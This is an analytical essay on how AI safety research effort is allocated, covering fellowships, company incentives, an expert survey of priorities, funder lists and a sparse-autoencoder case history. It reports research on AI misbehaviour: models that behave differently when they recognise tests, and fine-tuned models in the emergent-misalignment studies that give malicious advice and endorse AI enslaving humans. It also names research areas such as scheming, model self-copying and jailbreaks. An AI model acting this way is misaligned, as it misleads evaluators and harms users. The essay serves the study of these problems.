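Fellows usually work on something their mentor already studies, so their first paper and the recommendation that leads to a job are likely to be about the mentor's topic. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), which collects projects from four programmes, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

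Suppose research agenda A has eight mentors and agenda B has two. Each mentor trains four fellows, and one fellow in four becomes a mentor on the same agenda. A then has 16 mentors and B has four. The split stays at 80/20 however much the programme grows, and an agenda that starts with no mentors never gets any. This does no harm if 80/20 is the best split, but if B turns out to be more promising than people thought, training more fellows this way won't shift the balance towards it.

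Students can also influence what mentors work on. In 2024 the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. A popular topic can then attract mentors as well as fellows, which will increase its share of researchers.

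Programmes can change the balance by choosing different mentors or opening new tracks. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027: technical research, governance, biosecurity, strategy, theory, security, and founding and field-building. The last is for people who want to start organisations, which MATS says the field increasingly lacks. Company programmes reflect their sponsors' interests more directly. OpenAI's fellowship prioritises subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and prefers empirical work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

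MATS has responded to the worry about narrowness by saying that it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might succeed in different circumstances. Its mentors at the time covered interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, conflict between AI systems and several kinds of theory. One stream dealt with sudden jumps in AI ability, the problem that Soares thinks most researchers neglect. John Wentworth, who later compared the field to a drunk searching under a streetlight, was also a mentor.

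This is good evidence that MATS has not just picked popular topics. But a list of agendas doesn't show how many fellows worked on each, so most of them could have worked on only two or three. MATS also can't offer an approach if nobody is able to teach it.

Employers' demand may have the opposite effect. Teichman found that employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but he suggested that the field might gain more from people who could start new agendas. A fellowship that judges itself by how many alumni find jobs has good reason to train people to work on existing agendas, even if training people to start new ones would do more to fill gaps in the field.

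### Why researchers go to companies

Companies have the most capable models and the computers to run them. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Companies also pay far more than universities. The average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff.

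Working for an AI company doesn't guarantee better access to models. Some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Fellows at these companies often have less access than their title suggests. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's can't use its internal systems.

Influence over products may be a better reason to join a leading company. Someone has to build a safety idea into a working model without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Teichman found that this work can't be studied outside the leading companies. But the companies mostly give it to their own engineers, so a fellow who joins hoping to change a product could end up doing research they could have done elsewhere.

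Researchers at companies also give up some control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get approved, so a list of blocked papers would miss most of this effect. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered having plenty of freedom, but thought it would be harder to find now. Both accounts are from OpenAI, and other companies may be more or less strict.

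Outside researchers can criticise a company more freely, but they may need its help to learn anything. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Readers could at least see that evidence was missing, which they might never have known if Anthropic's own staff had done the study. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but this access still depends on company policy.

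Funders can make independent work more attractive by offering larger budgets, which Coefficient Giving encourages. These can pay for more computing and higher salaries, which reduces two of the companies' advantages, but no grant can give researchers influence over how a company trains its next model.

One more safety researcher would probably help METR more than a company that already has 200. METR had about 31 FTEs on the 2025 list, and in 2026 it assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a reason to move some people out of companies, as Coefficient Giving wants. The argument is weaker for a researcher whose colleagues listen to them when deciding whether to release a model, particularly if the replacement would care less about safety.

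### Whether AI could relieve the shortage

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, the field might need fewer people, or people with different skills. Employers told Teichman they expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were getting more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Demand would shift towards people who can choose good problems and judge the results.

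In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, which used ten target failures and included 28 human researchers for comparison. Such a comparison can show who is better at fixing a chosen problem, but not who is better at deciding which problems matter, which is mostly what disagreements about misallocation are about.

Human labour could still be scarce even if AI came to outperform people at some research tasks. Suppose a project takes 80 days of experiments and 20 days of human judgement, and AI takes over all the experiments. One researcher could then finish five projects in the time that one used to take. If there are plenty of worthwhile projects, each capable researcher becomes more valuable, and the shortage of senior people continues. If good ideas run out first, the field could need fewer researchers than it has.

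Automation could also make crowding worse. AI can probably take over work more easily on topics where a test immediately shows whether a method succeeded, and those topics already produce many papers. Researchers could respond by moving to problems that are harder to measure, but they might stay where AI is most useful if funders and employers keep rewarding the number of results.

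## What expert surveys and priority lists name as most promising

Counts of papers, grants and people show where effort goes, but not how much good it would do elsewhere. Experts can at least make an informed guess. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected such guesses for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They worried that funders and newcomers would otherwise follow the most visible laboratories and prevailing ideas, and crowd out less publicised work that might achieve more. Funders and governments have also published lists of the research they most want.

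### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories, leaving out governance. They started from a published review of safety problems in large language models and revised the result with about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team had picked as examples of work in each sub-area, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and skipped any sub-areas they didn't know. They made 546 assessments, about five for each sub-area.

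Respondents stated how far they agreed with two claims about a sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving its core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

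O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score", which can be at most 25. These sub-areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
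| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues counted six of the top ten sub-areas as being about better tests for dangerous abilities. Work on groups of interacting AI systems also ranked high, and the theory of how neural networks learn ranked last.

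Only 76 sub-areas have a rank, because the other 29 received fewer than three ratings on at least one question. The unranked ones include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. They are missing because of who responded, so their absence is not evidence of what experts think of them.

The published list of the 15 most promising sub-areas also contains a mistake. It should include only sub-areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Two sub-areas that met the standard are missing: communication protocols between AI systems, and alignment with the values of people who disagree.

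### What a few ratings can support

Only three people rated the importance of the top sub-area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered differently, the sub-area would have ranked lower.

| The third person's answer | Average importance | Promise score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (actual answer) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| 2 | 4.00 | 17.00 | joint 14th |
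| 1 | 3.67 | 15.58 | 23rd |

Scores based on more ratings are much steadier. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, which came sixth. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, its score would have fallen by 0.27. The same change would have lowered the top sub-area's score by 1.42.

Sub-areas with few ratings also tend to land at the extremes of a ranking. Suppose 70 percent of all experts would give a sub-area a 5. Three experts chosen at random would all give it a 5 about a third of the time, but sixteen would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The eight sub-areas with only three importance ratings include the top two and the bottom three. Chance may not fully explain this, since the bottom three all concern deep-learning theory, which is only distantly related to preventing disasters.

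The ratings aren't independent of each other either. Respondents chose whole categories, so the same few people often rated several related sub-areas. For example, the tests for weapons, deception and cyberattacks belong to one category, and the same three or four people probably put all of them in the top five.

The ranking is more reliable when limited to the 18 sub-areas with at least nine ratings on both questions. Monitoring AI agents then comes first, followed by detecting hidden abilities and improving evaluation methods. Six of the top seven sub-areas involve testing or monitoring AI systems, and the bottom three include two kinds of theory. The general preference for practical testing is therefore much better supported than the order of the top five.

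### What the questions leave out

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how crowded each sub-area already was. In principle, they didn't have to, because their tractability question asked what an extra $10 million would buy. In the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, the progress that an extra dollar buys is tractability multiplied by neglectedness. But respondents could answer the question well only if they knew how much money the sub-area was already getting, and the questionnaire didn't include that information.

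O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless described work on dangerous abilities as underfunded relative to its importance. Their survey evidence for this is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for talented people.

The scale is also too coarse to compare marginal values. Ten million dollars might bring "significant" progress in two sub-areas but achieve ten times as much in one as in the other. A sub-area that would prevent an accident killing 200 people could earn the same 5 for importance as one that would prevent human extinction. Researchers who, like Soares, worry mainly about extinction would learn little from the averages. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit also counts against slow research. Embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, ranked 59th.

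Respondents may have favoured their own fields, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. The scores for theoretical foundations suggest that the bias wasn't overwhelming. Between ten and twelve people rated each sub-area in that category, and even if they were favouring their own field, no sub-area scored above 13.1.

A more basic problem for finding neglected work is that a sub-area without papers has no authors to invite to the survey. Respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list, but nobody rated them.

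### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out eight sub-areas that respondents considered important but harder to advance with $10 million.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Security of hardware and software supply chains | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
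| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Running models in isolated, confidential hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |

O'Brien and colleagues' phrase "not tractable" is too strong for most of these sub-areas, because only two averaged below 3, the neutral answer. Understanding how models reason is even among their 15 most promising sub-areas.

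They suggest that these problems need larger programmes lasting several years. Funding on that scale now exists, as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 16 times the sum in the survey. But respondents didn't say whether $100 million would work where $10 million wouldn't. They might have given low ratings because the work is expensive, or because outsiders can't do it. For example, an AI company has to control access to its own models itself, and it already has a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying them.

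### Lists from funders and governments

Funders' lists show what they are willing to fund, which may differ from what they think is most important. Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas in its 2025 call for technical proposals, marking eight as favourites and three as subject to a high bar. It said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important ones.

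One of the three high-bar topics was new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that no existing approach would be sufficient, but still advised applicants with a choice of topics to pick something else. Someone who shares Soares's view would probably see this as an example of the field's misallocation. A funder might reply that it can't easily tell which new approaches are any good.

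*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) says that the organisers of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) Alignment Project deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the topics by academic discipline to attract people from outside the field. Many of the questions concern debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. UK AISI warns that the areas described in most detail are often just those its team and collaborators have worked on.

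The institute's alignment researchers have also proposed a way to find research gaps without asking people which problems they favour. In their research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, they observe that when nobody knows which problems are most critical, people work on those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. They suggest sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looking for the claims that lack support.

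Suppose such an argument needs five independent claims to be true, and four have a 90 percent chance and the fifth 20 percent. The argument has a 13 percent chance of being sound. Making one of the strong claims certain raises that to 15 percent, but raising the weak one to 40 percent doubles the argument's chance from 13 to 26 percent. This method can find important work that nobody is doing, but only if the sketch of the argument is right.

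*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a more international list that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people in 13 countries gave input, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The organisers drafted the list from earlier reports, then revised it over several rounds to keep what participants broadly agreed on. This method is good for finding work that few experts would object to, but it tends to miss good approaches that most of them doubt.

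The 2025 edition grouped research into risk assessment, development and control. The new one adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Casper and Mindermann also point out that a lack of research isn't always the problem. For example, ways to stop AI from producing images of child abuse are comparatively mature, but companies haven't adopted them widely or agreed on common standards. In such cases, work on getting companies to use existing methods may do more good than another research grant.

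### Areas that recur

The table compares the survey's ranks with Open Philanthropy's 21 areas and the Singapore Consensus's priorities by policy area. The matches are approximate because each list divides research differently.

| Area | Survey rank, out of 76 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception and hidden abilities | 3 and 6 | Favourite | Yes |
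| Monitoring and controlling untrusted AI systems | 4 and 15 | Favourite | Yes |
| Debate and other uses of AI to supervise AI | 32 (debate) | Part of a favourite | Yes |
| Resisting jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 51 | Favourite | Yes |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for weapons and cyberattack abilities | 2 and 5 | Separate call | Yes |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 7, 8 and 11 | Only in part | Yes |
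| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 1 | Separate call | No |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 13 | Favourite | No |
| Protecting model weights | 31 | No | No |
| Estimating how often a model will misbehave in rare situations | Not a sub-area | Favourite | No |
| Protecting users' mental health | Not a sub-area | No | Yes |

The top two rows have the most consistent support, and the Alignment Project also covers control. The last three rows each appear in only one source. Open Philanthropy's list leaves out tests of AI abilities, which it covered in a separate call, and mental health, which lay outside its focus on misaligned systems.

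The greatest disagreement is over removing dangerous knowledge from models. Casper and Mindermann recommend it for protection against biological weapons and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The survey's respondents ranked it 67th, but only four people rated its importance. Open-weight models had also become much more capable by 2026, so it may have become a higher priority since the survey.

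### Wanted but thinly worked

Several areas near the top of the table have few papers. Silva found hardly any papers on control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or multi-agent safety at the main conferences. But these areas differ a lot in how much other support they get.

Few papers cover tests for dangerous abilities, but funding for them isn't scarce. Evaluations and benchmarks took a large share of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues note that companies, nonprofits and government institutes all work on testing. Testing may also have become harder to do well. Casper and Mindermann report that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research noticed this in Claude 4.6 and concluded that its tests couldn't give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This problem makes better tests more important,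 but it may also mean that $10 million buys less progress than respondents expected.

Control has few papers too, but Redwood Research, which developed much of the approach, now has strong backing from Coefficient Giving. Debate is another small area. Survey respondents rated its importance 4.10 and its tractability 3.50 on average, with ten people answering each question. The area may grow, because Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote an early paper on debate, now leads Resolution.

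Multi-agent safety has the strongest case for being neglected. Every count that includes it shows few papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to work on it. All of its sub-areas in the survey ranked in the top 30, but no more than seven people rated any of them, and all of those people had chosen the category themselves. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to attack groups of agents to find their weaknesses, and to watch for coordinated misuse. Open Philanthropy's call covered only parts of the subject, such as secret messages between models.

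Some of the most popular work ranked lower in the survey. Feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th, although it includes much of what the Shallow Review calls sparse coding and reverse engineering, two of the review's larger agendas. But the seven people who rated the importance of this work disagreed sharply. Their average rating was 3.43, and ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would produce the same average and spread. A funder who looked only at the average would not see that several experts may consider the work essential.

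Testing interpretability methods for reliability ranked 13th, with much closer agreement. Open Philanthropy also asked for interpretability benchmarks, practical applications and alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach. Both sources therefore support moving some people to different work within interpretability, a smaller change than moving them out of it.

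### Why the lists might agree

Agreement between lists is strong evidence only if their authors reached the same conclusions independently. If the lists draw on the same source, an error in that source can make them all wrong.

Control may deserve its place on all four of these lists, but the lists are only partly independent of one another. Redwood Research developed control with money from Open Philanthropy and other funders. O'Brien and colleagues thank Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, among others, for comments. UK AISI says he is also an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, and it refers applicants to Redwood's own list of research ideas.

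Other lists share authors. Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper all worked on the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Bengio then sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which draws on that report, and Mindermann and Casper were two of the Consensus's lead writers. O'Brien and colleagues designed their survey before the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus appeared, but they recommend both to funders as further guides to priorities.

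Even the case for multi-agent safety relies partly on one organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It produced both the survey and the earlier study of company research by Delaney and colleagues, and Delaney commented on the survey.

Funders overlap as well. Jaan Tallinn contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, as did staff of FAR.AI and GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to both organizations when Tallinn was its only donor. Participants from Chinese companies and Asian governments are less likely to depend on the same money, so their agreement is more informative. But they were commenting on a draft, and people often find it easier to accept an item already on a list than to propose a new one.

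Funding can also create experts who later endorse the funded area. If a funder pays for papers on control, the next survey will invite the people who wrote them. O'Brien and colleagues propose asking future respondents for their own research areas and using the answers in the analysis. Researchers' enthusiasm for areas other than their own would then count as separate evidence.

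## Case histories of popular approaches and repeated work

Many interpretability researchers began working on sparse autoencoders after two teams published promising results in autumn 2023. Less than two years later, one of the leading groups made the method a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to interpret these numbers, but a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept gets its own combination of numbers. This works only if few concepts are active at once, because otherwise they interfere.

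A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those concepts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on small models whose activations were lists of 512 or 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. It gives every feature a strength of zero or more, then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

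(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + α × (sum of the strengths)

The first term favours accuracy, and the second favours using few features. Suppose one dictionary rebuilds an activation with an error of 1.0 and strengths that add up to 5, while another has an error of 0.6 and strengths that add up to 20. If α is 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 2.6, so training favours the first dictionary. If α is 0.01, the totals are 1.05 and 0.8, so it favours the second.

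Neither term measures whether the features mean anything to people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a language model read passages in which a feature was active, describe what the passages had in common, and use that description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one the language model described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

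On average, the features scored far higher than those from older methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers of the model and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that either the method or the automated scoring might work less well there.

### From two papers to a research programme

Cunningham and colleagues released their paper in September 2023, and in October Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied a very similar method to a tiny one-layer model. The idea was already in circulation, since Cunningham and colleagues built on work that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had posted on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, and Anthropic had been discussing its own efforts in public updates.

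The second paper was useful, even though it looks like duplication. The two teams studied different models and reached similar conclusions, which gave other researchers more reason to trust the method than either paper alone would have. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) credit the two papers with starting the wave of work that followed.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. By May, Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Other groups trained large collections of autoencoders for anyone to use, or built benchmarks to compare them.

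Many papers proposed better designs for sparse autoencoders. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, changed the design to improve the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features in use. Researchers could measure that trade-off precisely, so they could see their progress. But nobody had a list of the concepts a model really uses, and a more accurate autoencoder might be no better at finding them.

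### The practical tests

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a task on which success would be hard to fake, so they chose probing, which means predicting something about a text from a model's activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. If an autoencoder's features match real concepts, a probe built from a few of those features should need fewer examples and make fewer silly mistakes than a standard one.

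They collected 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. On each task they picked whichever of several standard methods did best on validation data, then tested it on new examples. They repeated this with autoencoder-based probes among the options. With plenty of data, they picked autoencoder probes on 14 tasks, but average performance on the new examples fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, when some labels were wrong or when the kind of test example was unfamiliar.

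The team had published an earlier post on the same question, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* it described the new results as "substantially more negative". The paper reports that autoencoders had at first seemed promising for several other uses, including finding errors in datasets, but simpler methods did about as well.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a task with practical value, detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful. They trained probes on some ways of disguising a harmful request and tested them on others. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

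| Probe | On familiar kinds of request | On unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor | Much worse |

Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders discarded information the probe needed.

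Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was probably "somewhat over invested in them". They stopped prioritising fundamental work on the method but still recommended using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behaviour. Autoencoders had helped them notice that many of their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited.

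The two studies are less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. They had also worked on the gated design, so they had reason to want good results. That makes their disappointing results more credible, though a different group might have chosen tasks that suited autoencoders better. Smith and colleagues said that their own result alone would not have made them change direction, and cited other groups' failed attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour.

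### After the change of direction

Some researchers then turned to pragmatic interpretability, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines as applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems, with success on test tasks as a guide. Nanda and several colleagues argued for it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The review estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on this agenda in 2025. Its estimate for sparse coding was higher, so researchers had not abandoned the older approach.

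*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes this change, arguing that researchers who must always beat simple methods on a measurable task will end up keeping whatever beats them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Understanding would then stop being a separate goal, because performance alone would decide which projects survive. The worry is reasonable, since the field had just spent more than a year improving one convenient measure. Still, it is harder to do well on a practical task by accident than to get a low reconstruction error by accident.

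Evidence against the original way of judging features also grew. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with one part fixed at random values and only the rest trained got interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. In one version, where a random projection determined each feature's activity, about 30 percent of the features still scored above 0.7. A high score therefore doesn't show that training has found a concept the model uses.

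Others kept trying to improve or explain the method. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes an account of features based on the model's weights, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes another change to the training procedure. This work could be persistence in a failing programme, or the small continuing effort that a doubtful but possible approach deserves. Smith and colleagues themselves wanted some of it to continue, with less attention to reconstruction error and more to why autoencoders fail.

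### What the field lost and learned

The waste in this episode came more from a shared assumption than from repeated work. Teams tried many designs, but most assumed that a more accurate and sparser reconstruction would yield more useful features. As in the earlier example, adding more such designs could not raise the chance of success above the chance that the assumption was right.

Researchers did learn things that they might otherwise have learned later. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked, and think companies could use them now to monitor models cheaply. They also found that average interpretability scores can mislead, because the average counts rarely active features as much as constantly active ones. Later researchers who want to decompose a model's activity will know much better what can go wrong.

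Some of these negative results could have come sooner. Linear probes date from 2016, and researchers could have compared them with autoencoders on small models in late 2023. The random-baseline test needed no new technology either, and interpretability researchers already had a precedent in the 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which used similar checks to expose flaws in popular methods of explaining image classifiers.

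Suppose 50 people were working on autoencoders and a convincing test had come six months earlier. If a third of them had moved to other work as a result, that work would have gained about eight person-years. A test by five people over six months would have taken two and a half person-years. The field's net gain would depend on how much better the other work was than the autoencoder research.

However, an early test might have convinced nobody. Defenders could have blamed the small models or the crude first designs, and they might have been right. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The negative results were convincing by 2025 because researchers had by then tried large models and better designs. A sensible plan in 2023 would have been to run practical tests on each new design as it was developed.

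### Segerie's warning in 2023

Before either of the 2023 papers appeared, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie said he was sceptical of Anthropic's attempt to solve superposition with a learned dictionary (*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, August 2023).

He mainly argued that whatever someone hopes to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve more easily without it. A company that discovered its model was deceiving people, for example, would more likely have done so by prompting the model than by examining its activations. He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to use them or to one that recognises them in photographs.

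Segerie also thought that too many newcomers were choosing the topic:

- At the end of a training course called ARENA in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability.
- Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical ones.
- Interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and some people who failed to get in lost their motivation.

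He blamed the subject's appeal to people with a background in mathematics, and admitted that he had steered too many students towards it. These figures come from a few programmes that a critic chose, but even some of his opponents accepted that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

One of those opponents, Richard Ngo, otherwise disagreed strongly. He argued that people can't foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone understood it. On this view, a better understanding of neural networks is worth pursuing even if every proposed use looks weak. But the same argument supports any basic research, so a funder can't use it to decide how many people should work on this kind.

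Abram Demski replied that much of Segerie's critique amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and that the remedy was better work. Ryan Greenblatt partly agreed with Segerie. He thought that attempts to explain a model from its smallest parts would be useful only if they met a very ambitious standard. He estimated that a good enough explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

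In 2023, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability as a way to create new tools whose uses would become clear later. But he also wanted researchers to try it on practical tasks, because a task "keeps you honest". He later helped produce Google DeepMind's negative results, which came from a test close to what he had asked for.

More general defences have appeared since. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could find it, but argues that training is unlikely to produce such a network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* observes that someone who prefers to wait and see should still hope that somebody else does the research.

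The practical tests support Segerie's main argument in the case of autoencoders and probing. They support his wider conclusion less strongly, because a linear probe also reads a model's activations and is itself a simple interpretability tool. Some of the alternatives he called neglected have done well. He recommended monitoring the reasoning that models write in English, and in 2025 researchers from several organisations jointly warned developers to preserve the ability to do so.

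### A surprising result that others could test

Many researchers also converged on emergent misalignment, with better results. In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, for which they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice and declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of these questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

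Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become malicious, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter.

Other groups extended the finding within months. In June, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports had the same effect. Up to 40 percent of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough for almost anyone to study. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were both on this team, having moved quickly to the new topic after stepping back from autoencoders.

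In the same month, researchers at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activity before and after the harmful training, and found a feature linked to villainous characters in fiction and elsewhere. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage. Smith and colleagues had said autoencoders might still be worthwhile for this kind of exploratory work.

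Each follow-up had to reproduce the basic effect before it could study anything new, so the field got replications without anyone setting out to do them. This was easy because the original claim concerned behaviour that anyone could observe, and a team that failed to reproduce it would have known within days. A team checking whether a feature matches a model's real concept has no similarly direct way to find out that the claim has failed.

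Fast follow-up is evidence that a result is real, but weaker evidence that the topic is important. Many researchers may have chosen to study emergent misalignment partly because the experiments are cheap and the answers are striking, which is what worries Wentworth.

### Wentworth's account of why easy problems win

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compares most of the field to a man looking for his keys under a streetlight, and explains how this could happen even if nobody intends it.

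His first explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, understands the problem better, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another area. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small results. He keeps going, and funders keep paying him, because everyone can see that he has results, even though nobody can easily measure whether they will help humanity survive. After enough rounds, most of the people left are working on problems that produce visible results.

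He thinks companies apply a similar filter. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer advice from a safety expert whose views allow it, and that expert's ideas then shape the company's research.

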